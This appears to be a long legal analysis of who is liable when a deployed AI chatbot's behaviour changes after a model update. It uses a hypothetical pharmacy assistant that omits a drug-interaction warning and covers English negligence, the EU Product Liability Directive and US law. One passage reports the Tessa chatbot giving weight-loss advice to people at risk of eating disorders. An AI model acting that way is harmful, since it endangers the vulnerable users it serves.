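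The ruling, issued by a court of first instance in interim proceedings, has limits as a precedent. Google stressed on 11 June that the decision was not yet final, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A day later, Tech Times reported in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) that the company would appeal. A Berlin court had taken a different view on 1 June, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It held that users understand such summaries as digests of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial communication. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile.

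The injunction also did not require fault. Under the German rule that LG München I applied, anyone who causes such an interference must stop it. A claim for damages under the same part of the civil code would normally require intent or negligence, so a company could be ordered to stop the interference without owing damages for it.

Google was both developer and deployer, and the court relied on both roles. It attributed the summaries to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. A pharmacy chain with a rented model also offers the AI to users. It cannot change the weights, but it chooses the model, writes the instructions and decides whether to show the answers. The German rule also covers anyone who knowingly contributes to an interference and has the legal power to prevent it, so a deployer probably could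 not avoid an injunction just because it doesn't control the weights.

### Who owes a duty of care?

English law would probably treat a company's chatbot much as the Canadian tribunal did. The fullest guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, drafted by Lavy, Munden and others. It isn't binding, but a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the taskforce (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, so this one may well influence the courts too.

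For false statements, the drafters ask who made or adopted the statement. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a detailed summary by another law firm, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as communicating with its authority. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to be treated as having made them. A business may be in a better position if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and explains that nobody reviews it. This approach gives disclaimers more weight than the Munich ruling did, but a disclaimer would help little in a case of injury. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use a notice to exclude liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

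The pharmacy's answer about ibuprofen may have been entirely true. The dose could have been correct for most adults, and the fault was what the assistant left out. The customer would therefore probably sue for ordinary negligence, and would have to prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and foreseeable harm.

Duty should be the easiest of these to establish against the chain. Using AI as a tool usually makes little difference to whether a professional owes a duty. The drafters give the example of a radiologist, who owes the patient the same duty with or without AI. A pharmacist who answers a question about painkillers at the counter must take care, and it would be odd if the chain could escape that duty by answering on its website.

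The customer would have to show that a person or organisation, such as the chain or its staff, was careless. An employer is automatically liable for many wrongs that its employees commit at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. But a deployer has no vicarious liability for an AI system, because the system has no legal personality and cannot commit a wrong of its own.

An organisation could be liable even if it was not careless. Some duties are *non-delegable*, which means that an organisation can hand over the work but stays liable if the work goes wrong. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists examples from the legal statement, including an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's treatment of its patients. A National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in the tool even if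 the trust had taken every reasonable step. It could then seek a contribution from the developer. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the discussion of non-delegable duties first appears in the final version of the statement.

It is doubtful that the pharmacy chain owes a non-delegable duty. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited these duties mainly to people who are vulnerable or dependent and already in the defendant's care. A hospital patient fits that description, but an anonymous visitor to a website probably does not. A customer whose warfarin the chain dispenses every month has a better argument. The *Woodland* test also requires negligence by whoever did the delegated work, so even if the chain owes the duty, the customer could lose if no supplier was careless.

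The customer would find it harder to show that the developer owed a duty. The drafters distinguish between a single-purpose tool and a general-purpose model. The maker of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, because such a model has so many possible uses.

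This reasoning only partly fits the pharmacy case. The developer does not know what the chain uses its model for, but it surely knows that some customers build health products on it and that people ask chatbots about medicines. A court could find that harm from missing medical warnings was generally foreseeable and still decline to impose a duty towards every patient of every business that uses the model. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise duties to an indeterminate class of people.

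According to the legal statement, as A&O Shearman reports it, a court may more readily find that an application developer or another supplier took on a duty of care if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. This could matter a great deal for behavioural drift. The idea draws on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association*, a 2023 case about stolen cryptocurrency. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that developers who actively updated the software owed fiduciary duties to the cryptocurrency's owners, because the updates showed control. The court did not decide whether the developers owed those duties, which are stricter than the duty of care in negligence.

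A&O Shearman's lawyers acknowledge that companies might avoid safety updates if repairing a fault makes them liable, but they think two other incentives will outweigh this. If a court finds a duty anyway, failing to update could breach it. An unrepaired fault also makes injuries, and therefore claims, more likely.

The reply works well for a firm that probably owes a duty anyway, such as the maker of the scan-reading tool. It is weaker for the developer of a general-purpose model, which may owe injured strangers no duty until its updates help to create one. Such a developer still has commercial reasons to repair its product, so the practical effect may be small. The argument would also have to be extended to help the pharmacy's customer, because the drafters had in mind updates that reduce risks, and nothing suggests that the developer moved the alias for that reason. Even so, the developer's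 power to change every customer's product overnight is evidence of control.

### What would a careful deployer have done?

A defendant breaches its duty if it does less than a reasonable person in its position would have done. Courts compare professionals with a reasonable body of their profession. According to A&O Shearman, the drafters expect courts to look at industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested the model. They think a professional who fails to check that a new system suits the task, or who exercises no oversight over its outputs, is probably in breach. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that healthcare providers should train staff before deploying such tools. A professional who does not understand a tool will struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care.

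Oversight is easy to picture when a radiologist reads a scan with software and then signs the report. A customer service assistant that answers questions overnight has no one reviewing its answers, and requiring review of every answer would end the service. For a product like this, oversight more plausibly means sampling conversations, following up complaints and retesting after changes.

American judges sometimes express the standard as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if

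*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar factors without the algebra. Suppose that 1,000 customers a year ask the pharmacy's assistant about warfarin and painkillers, that 200 of them get no warning, and that one in 200 of those has a serious bleed, with losses of £50,000. The expected loss is about £50,000 a year. Rerunning the chain's existing tests whenever the model changes might cost a few hundred pounds each time. The figures are invented, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the precaution is still cheap in comparison.

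A single retest might not have been enough. If the assistant leaves out the warning in two conversations out of ten, asking the question once has a 20% chance of revealing the problem. Asking it ten times raises the chance to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A chain that knew its model's answers varied would have trouble explaining why it asked only once.

The drafters suggest that a professional may also occasionally be negligent for *not* using AI, for example a radiologist who ignores a system that would have found the cancer. A&O Shearman's lawyers think this is likely to matter only where the choice of tool could greatly affect the result. The pharmacy case falls far short of that, because a printed list of dangerous drug combinations would have been enough.

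### Does it matter that nobody foresaw this particular change?

The chain's best argument is that it knew language models are generally unreliable but had no idea that an update would weaken this warning this month. If a defendant has to foresee only that "something may go wrong", harm would be foreseeable to nearly everyone who uses AI.

English and Scottish courts have had to decide how precisely a defendant must have been able to foresee an accident to be liable for it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals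 and, a minute or two later, a previously unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the court considered an eruption a different kind of accident.

The pharmacy case looks much more like *Hughes*. The chain tested the assistant with the same question about warfarin and ibuprofen, so it had foreseen that a missing warning could lead to bleeding. It doesn't need to have foreseen the update. The result might be different if the new version had given dangerous advice on repairing a gas boiler to a customer who mentioned the cold, because a company running a medicines service would have had little reason to foresee that.

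The legal statement's view of autonomous behaviour is broadly consistent with this. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a developer or deployer may be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless it was unforeseeable. Disputed cases will depend on what exactly has to be foreseeable. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, which discusses the January draft, highlights opaque systems and whether the manner of their failure was predictable. Deployers will often win if courts define the manner of failure narrowly, as "this update removed this warning", but seldom if courts define it as "an update removed a safety message", because that kind of event is well documented. The broader definition seems closer to *Hughes*, although no English court has yet had to choose between the two for a language model.

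But a defendant is not careless merely because the harm was foreseeable. Suppose the chain had pinned a snapshot of the model, repeated its tests every week, and added a rule outside the model that displayed a warning whenever a conversation mentioned both medicines. If a rare server fault had still suppressed the warning for one customer, the chain would have a good defence to a negligence claim, though it might still be strictly liable for a defective product. So a deployer that knows in general that models are unstable has a reason to take precautions, and it is careless if it fails to take reasonable ones that would have worked.

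California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers deployers as well as developers. If Moffatt had sued Air Canada in California under this law, the airline could not have argued that its chatbot was responsible for itself.

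Under the statute, a defendant may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence the law allows, and point to the fault of other people or companies. The statute also does not create liability, so the injured person still has to prove the whole claim. In California, the pharmacy could not argue that the assistant had dropped the warning of its own accord, but it could argue that the developer changed the model without notice and that a careful chain would not have discovered this in time. Much of the evidence would be the same for both arguments. The statute may therefore matter most for highly autonomous agents. The taskforce itself says that English courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for such agents without developing the existing law.

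### The Tessa chatbot

One deployer has already faced a change in its chatbot that it said it knew nothing about. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa to people at risk of eating disorders. Researchers had designed Tessa to give only prewritten replies, and a company called Cass operated it. In late May 2023, days before the charity was due to close its human helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, including a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa offline.

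In Kate Wells's June 2023 report for NPR, Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that the charity's contract covered the change. The charity's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the feature, which it would not have approved.

Wells also found an earlier warning from October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks and telling users to avoid "unhealthy" food. The charity passed on her screenshots, and the wording disappeared. Rauws attributed this incident to the scripted part of the system, not the generative feature. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, denied that her team had written any such script.

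If Thompson's account is right, the charity had a better excuse than the pharmacy chain. It had chosen a system that was supposed to be unable to compose its own replies, while the chain had chosen an alias over a fixed snapshot. But the October complaint weakens the excuse. By then the charity knew that Tessa had, for whatever technical reason, given diet advice that its designers disowned. A careful organisation would have asked Cass to explain, which might have revealed the upgrade. If Rauws is right about the contract, the charity had agreed to upgrades and could have asked what they contained.

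No judgment settles the Tessa dispute, but it shows why "we did not know" is often an incomplete answer. Negligence also covers what a defendant *ought* to have known, and one bad answer can make the next one foreseeable, even if nobody knows the cause. The Munich judges reasoned similarly. They were willing to consider a duty to check a summary only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained, and Google had not compared the text with its sources.

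### Proving what caused the injury

The customer in hospital also has to show that the chain's carelessness caused the injury. The test is normally whether the injury would have happened but for the breach, and the customer must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. They need to prove that the assistant gave no warning, that a careful chain would have prevented the omission, and that they would have followed a warning. Doctors can help establish that ibuprofen caused the bleeding.

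Unstable behaviour complicates the first two points. If the customer's lawyer asks the assistant the same question a month later, it will probably give the warning, since it does so in eight conversations out of ten. The model may also have changed again by then. A single later answer, with or without the warning, therefore proves almost nothing about what the assistant told the customer.

A fair experiment would compare the old and new versions over many repetitions. The drafters of the legal statement mention such simulations as a possible form of expert evidence. Suppose an expert finds that the old version omitted the warning in a proportion *q*₀ of conversations and the new one in a proportion *q*₁. If the update only added failures to those that would have happened anyway, the probability that it was responsible for a given omission is

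(*q*₁ − *q*₀) / *q*₁

If the old version failed in 1% of conversations (*q*₀) and the updated version fails in 20% (*q*₁), the probability that the update caused the failure is 95%, which satisfies the "more likely than not" test. If the old version had failed in 12%, the probability would be only 40%, and the customer could not show by this method that the update was to blame. The probability exceeds one half only if the update more than doubles the failure rate. English judges have been wary of deciding an individual's claim on statistics alone, so a favourable figure would help the customer but not guarantee success.

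The experiment is possible only if both versions still exist and somebody knows which one answered the customer. A developer may have retired the old version, and many developers don't publish which snapshot an alias used on a given day. If the cause was a server fault or a change to a safety filter, no snapshot would reproduce the answer.

The customer can avoid much of this difficulty by alleging a different breach: that the chain was careless to let a variable system give medical warnings without a fixed rule as a backstop, rather than that it missed the update. Such a rule would have displayed the warning whether the omission came from the update, a server fault or chance, so the customer would not need to prove which. The chain could answer that fixed rules were not normal practice at the time. That is a dispute about the standard of care, and a court can hear expert evidence on it without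 anyone having to reconstruct a model that no longer exists.

### Missing records

The most useful evidence is likely to be the chain's own log, with the full conversation, the time, the standing instructions in force and whatever version name the developer's server returned. If the chain kept no log, the customer may have only a memory of the exchange or a screenshot, but the lack of a log can also weaken the chain's own case.

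If a defendant's failure to keep records contributed to gaps in the evidence, English courts may draw inferences from those gaps or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably. Deka Chambers connects this approach with *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). A ship's worker had lost some of his hearing, and his employer had never measured the noise on board, although it owed its workers a duty to do so. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach makes proof difficult risks adverse findings. If a court decides that a careful pharmacy would have kept records of its assistant's advice, the chain would face a similar risk.

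Moffatt won part of the case because Air Canada did not support some of its arguments with evidence. The airline disputed the amount of the bereavement fare but gave no figure of its own, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different fare and accepted the one Moffatt had heard by telephone. Air Canada also lost its argument based on contract terms because it did not produce them.

A missing log does not prove everything a claimant alleges. The chain might have deleted health conversations quickly to protect its customers' privacy, and an adjudicator would have to consider that explanation. American federal courts penalise missing electronic records in fewer circumstances. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the main sanctions apply only if a party lost information it should have kept for litigation. A judge may tell the jury to presume that the information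 was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule would not usually apply to a company that never recorded the conversations, though a jury might still wonder why a medicines service kept no record of its advice.

In rare cases English courts have relaxed the but-for test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed a cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and medical science could not establish whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final legal statement also expands on material contribution, a related doctrine for harm with several causes. The *Fairchild* approach would probably not help the pharmacy's customer, even though the customer has a personal injury, the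 only kind of harm for which courts have used it. In *Fairchild* science could not identify the cause, whereas here the cause may be unknown only because nobody kept a log or an old version of the model. A court is more likely to deal with that by drawing inferences against whoever should have kept them.

The chain may also argue that the customer was partly to blame, which would reduce the damages without defeating the claim. The drafters think this defence is more likely to succeed in commercial disputes, for instance where a user fails "to intervene when errors first emerge" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). A patient who remembered a doctor's clear instruction never to take ibuprofen with warfarin would be open to the same criticism. The criticism would be weaker if the patient had forgotten the instruction and asked the pharmacy for that reason, as pharmacies encourage people to do.

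## When is a changed model a defective product?

The pharmacy's customer may still have a claim for a defective product even if they cannot prove that anyone was careless, because that claim depends on how safe the product was. The main European law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a directive from 1985, when few products changed after they were sold.

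### Is a hosted model a product?

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product even if it runs on a supplier's computers, so a hosted model seems to qualify. Recital 13 in the Council's text of the Directive treats the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of a directive, do not bind courts but help them interpret the articles.

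The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and a chatbot's answer resembles such content. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar distinction under the old directive in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), holding that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A columnist had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

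Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, calls hosted chatbots a contentious case. In his example, a user with a fever asks a chatbot for medical advice, and he concludes that the maker of the user's computer or phone would not be liable. That is surely right, but it leaves open whether the chatbot's maker would be liable. He also expects AI systems to work mostly as parts of physical products. This fits a smart fridge better than a pharmacy's website, and it is hard to reconcile with recital 13.

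There is a reasonable argument that *Krone* does not protect the pharmacy's suppliers. In that case the newspaper worked as it should, and the columnist made the mistake. But the assistant's software composes the answer itself and includes the warning in only some conversations, which looks like a malfunction. Also, under Recital 17, live traffic data can form part of a navigation system even though it is plainly information. No court has decided the point because the Directive is too new, and a decision against the customer would end this claim.

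Software shared free of charge outside any business is exempt from product liability rules. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects, so a company that used a volunteer project's model in its product could be the only possible defendant.

### How safe does it have to be?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, whatever the particular customer believed. They consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A pharmacy's assistant, which carries the pharmacy's name and serves people who take medicines, would probably have to meet a higher standard than a general chatbot. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make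 an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat box about possible mistakes would not help the chain much.

Nobody can reasonably expect a language model to be perfect, so a court would need a way to decide how many missing warnings are too many. Izquierdo Grau mentions two tests that other legal scholars have proposed for products that learn or behave unpredictably. The first compares the product's risk with the risk if a human did the same job. A pharmacist who forgot the danger of ibuprofen with warfarin one time in five would soon lose the job. The second is whether the maker could have avoided the behaviour through a reasonable alternative, and a fixed rule that displays the warning would have been cheap. The assistant fails both tests, although the second brings back much of the argument about whether the maker took enough care, which strict liability is supposed to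 avoid.

The chain might point out that the same assistant warned eight customers out of ten. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that when a production series of pacemakers had an abnormal risk of failure, a court could treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without proof that the particular one was faulty. Recital 30 now adopts this idea. If all conversations with one version of a model count as a series, the customer can prove the defect by showing how often that version omits the warning, even if nobody can reproduce the conversation.

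Courts must also consider a product's ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after its release. Under Recital 32, a maker remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Izquierdo Grau thinks this criterion should apply to generative AI, as opposed to systems that stay the same after release. But a hosted model's weights normally stay fixed between updates, however much it is used, so a pinned snapshot generates text without learning anything. The criterion better fits an agent that stores its past interactions and acts on them later. The reference to new features may also cover updates, though the Directive has a separate and more important rule for those.

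Article 7 also mentions products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", and recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. A smoke alarm that fails to sound in a fire is defective even though it did not start the fire. The pharmacy's assistant has other purposes, such as answering questions about doses, but it had standing instructions to warn about dangerous combinations. The customer could fairly compare the missing warning to a smoke alarm's failure to sound.

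### Defects that arise after the sale

A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. For example, it is not liable for a kettle that left the factory in good order and then corroded in a damp shed. Without an exception, this defence would greatly help the pharmacy chain, because its assistant gave the warning almost every time at launch.

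Article 11(2) of the Directive contains the exception. The manufacturer loses the defence if the defect is due to any of these causes and the cause is within its control:

- software, including updates and upgrades
- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification of the product

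"Control" has a wide meaning here. A manufacturer has it if it supplies an update itself, authorises or consents to someone else supplying one, or is able to supply updates, even through another company. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television whose maker advertises it with a video app that the owner has to download from another company's website. If the app later becomes defective, the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker.

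The pharmacy chain connected its assistant to an alias that, according to the documentation, would move to later versions of the model. That looks very much like consent to the developer's updates. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, but the chain wrote this connection itself. It can also change its own assistant whenever it likes. The chain therefore has control, in the legal sense, over the update that removed the warning, even though it could not see that update or change the model's weights.

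The exception does not depend on whether the weights changed. A new safety filter or a routing fault like those at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 still falls under software or a related service. Pinning a snapshot would have prevented this update, but if the developer published a version that corrected a dangerous fault and the chain stayed on the old one, the customer could argue that the assistant lacked an update it needed for safety. The Directive imposes no duty to provide updates (Recital 51), and a product is not defective just because a better version exists (Article 7(3)). But a pinned version with a known, serious fault is still a risk for whoever keeps using it.

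### Evidence and presumptions

The customer bears the burden of proof, but the companies hold nearly all the technical evidence. Under Article 9, once the customer has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. According to recital 42, the evidence can include documents the defendant has to compile for the case, such as a list of which model version answered on which days. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's bill expressly allows such orders, while Finland's lets courts order disclosure only of evidence that already exists.

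Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a customer who sues the chain alone cannot use it to get the developer's records of when the alias moved. This is a practical reason to sue both companies.

If a defendant does not disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. This may not help against a chain that never kept logs and so has nothing to disclose. Recital 46 supports a presumption where a product lacks a logging function, but only if another law requires one. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use. An assistant's recommendation to take fifty tablets at once might count as an obvious malfunction, but a missing sentence in an otherwise sensible answer is less clearly one.

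Article 10(4) may help the customer most. It applies if, despite disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove. The customer then only has to show that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show such difficulty. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws, notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The Directive does not clearly permit this, so courts may have to decide whether it is allowed.

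Product liability also changes the comparison used to assess causation. In negligence, a customer who blames a missed update has to compare the new version with the old one. If the old version omitted the warning in 12% of conversations and the new one omits it in 20%, the update was probably not the cause. Under the Directive, the natural comparison is with a product as safe as people are entitled to expect, even if the old version was also poor. If such a product would omit the warning in 1% of conversations, the probability that the defect explains the omission is (20 − 1)/20, or 95%.

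### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company can also escape liability through the development risk defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so what the company itself knew does not matter. If the product remains within the manufacturer's control after launch, knowledge that becomes available during that time counts too.

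The chain could have discovered the missing warning by asking the assistant the same question ten or twenty times, a test that requires no advanced science. It might argue instead that nobody could have predicted which conversations would lack the warning. An English court rejected a similar argument under the old directive in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Suppliers knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even though nobody could identify the individual bags. Unpredictable variation between a model's answers is now a well-known risk, so this defence is unlikely to help deployers much.

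Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances. Covington lists nine that have chosen to keep it, sometimes with exceptions: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland has never had it and does not plan to introduce it.

### Who can claim, and for what?

The Directive covers only damage suffered by people, although an insurer that has paid the victim may take over the claim and a consumer organisation may bring one on victims' behalf. The hospitalised customer could recover medical costs and lost earnings, but compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The old directive's €500 threshold for property damage disappears, as Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, points out to small software firms in Austria. Under recital 20, there may be no loss if the owner of lost data can restore it from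 a backup for free.

Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property or data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not support a claim on their own either. Moffatt's overpriced air ticket and the Munich publisher's damaged reputation would therefore fall outside the Directive. Many deployers use assistants to quote prices or screen job applicants, and the Directive covers few of the mistakes those assistants are most likely to make. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

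An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. Izquierdo Grau finds a fixed period awkward for products that keep changing, but accepts that ten years may be long enough because such products become obsolete quickly.

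### Older products and late transposition

The Directive covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products released after 9 December, but the old directive covers only those released before 9 December, so neither law would have applied to a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

The old directive still applies to older products, and it has no exception for defects that arise through updates. Suppose the chain launched its assistant in September 2026 and the developer moved the alias in January 2027. The chain would argue that the old law applies and that the defect did not exist at launch. The customer would reply that the update created a new product. Recital 40 supports the customer if the update was a *substantial* modification, because the product then counts as reaching the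 market when the change takes place, but an ordinary update does not have this effect.

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing hazard or increases the risk. The lost warning clearly increases the risk, but it is less clear that the chain failed to foresee it. A careful chain would have written in its risk assessment that updates might weaken safety messages, and could then argue that this update was not substantial. It would be odd if good planning kept a customer under the weaker law, and a court might avoid that result by requiring the chain to have foreseen the particular change in its assessment. For the developer,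 a new model version released after 8 December may simply be a new product.

A directive also needs national legislation to take effect between private parties. Reed Smith described the position in August 2026 as follows:

| Position in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
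| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the final vote on its new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press statement, 2026). The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Austrian government, by contrast, had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

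If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. But a victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a customer in Vienna might have a weaker claim than one in Munich for the same missing warning. The Viennese customer could seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay, but that case is much harder to win.

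### The claim against the developer

If the new Directive applies, the hosted model would count as a component of the assistant, because the definition covers intangible items and related services. Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component was integrated into the product within the product manufacturer's control and made that product defective. The chain chose the model and connected it, so the main dispute would be whether the model itself was defective.

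The developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to work as a drug-interaction checker. It could also cite Article 7(3), under which a product is not defective solely because a better one was already on the market. The old version's better record would therefore not be enough on its own to prove a defect. The customer would answer that people foreseeably ask language models about medicines, and that a model is unsafe for that use if it often omits a safety warning despite clear instructions.

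Component makers have a further defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from its manufacturer. This is probably the developer's best argument, because the chain designed a medicines service that relied on a variable model, with no fixed rule as a backup. But the design had worked almost every time until the developer changed the model. The case against the developer would be considerably stronger if an expert found that other well-instructed assistants had lost similar warnings after the same update.

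If the developer is outside the Union, the customer can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the Union. If there is neither, a fulfilment service provider can be liable. This is a company that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods, none of which hosted software needs. Distributors and some online platforms can be liable only after these companies, and can avoid liability by promptly naming their own supplier or a responsible company in the Union. The company that built the assistant may therefore be the only one in the model's supply chain that the customer can sue within the Union.

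### The claim against the supplier of the assistant

The chain developed the assistant, so it is the manufacturer of the finished product, even though it charges nothing for the service. Its liability expressly extends to damage from a defective component. If the chain had bought the assistant from an application developer, that firm would be the manufacturer, and the chain could become one too by putting its own name on the product. A chain that passed on another firm's branded assistant might be a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the victim asks it to identify its supplier, or a responsible company in the Union, and it fails to do so within a month.

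The chain cannot reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the developer. If both are liable, they are liable *jointly and severally*, so the customer can collect the full amount from either. With damages of €50,000, the customer could collect all of it from the chain, which could then seek a share from the developer under national law. The customer's own fault can reduce the award.

The chain is therefore easier to hold liable than the developer. It presented the product as a source of advice on medicines, consented to the updates, and cannot blame the design of someone else's finished product. Its best defences are the exclusion of information and, if it launched the assistant before 9 December, the old law. Careful testing might have prevented the injury, but it would be no defence if the warning was still missing.

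### England

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which brought the old directive into British law, defines a product as "any goods or electricity". In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), a judge in the Court of Appeal suggested that a disk carrying a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. That case concerned a contract, but the distinction is one reason lawyers doubt that the Act covers pure software. An English customer might have a product liability claim if they used the assistant on a faulty touchscreen kiosk in the shop, but probably not if they used the same software on the website.

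The Act has another weakness for people harmed by an update. A producer can defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, and adding software to the definition of a product would not remove that defence. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing whether and how the regime should cover software. For now, customers in England have to rely mainly on negligence or contract. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a chain with shops in Liverpool and Belfast could face strict liability for its assistant only in Belfast.

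### The United States

American courts have long distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's content was not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product. A chatbot that gives medical advice partly resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts.

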